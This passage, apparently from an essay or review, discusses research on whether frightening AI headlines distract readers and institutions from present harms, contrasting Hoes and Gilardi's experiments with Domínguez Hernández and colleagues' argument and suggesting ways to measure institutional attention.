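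The experiments count against the claim that frightening headlines make individual readers indifferent to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, treats the effect on institutions as an open question. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas make documented harms harder to see. To test that argument, researchers would need to count hearings, grants and news stories before and after the warnings spread, instead of asking readers how worried they are.
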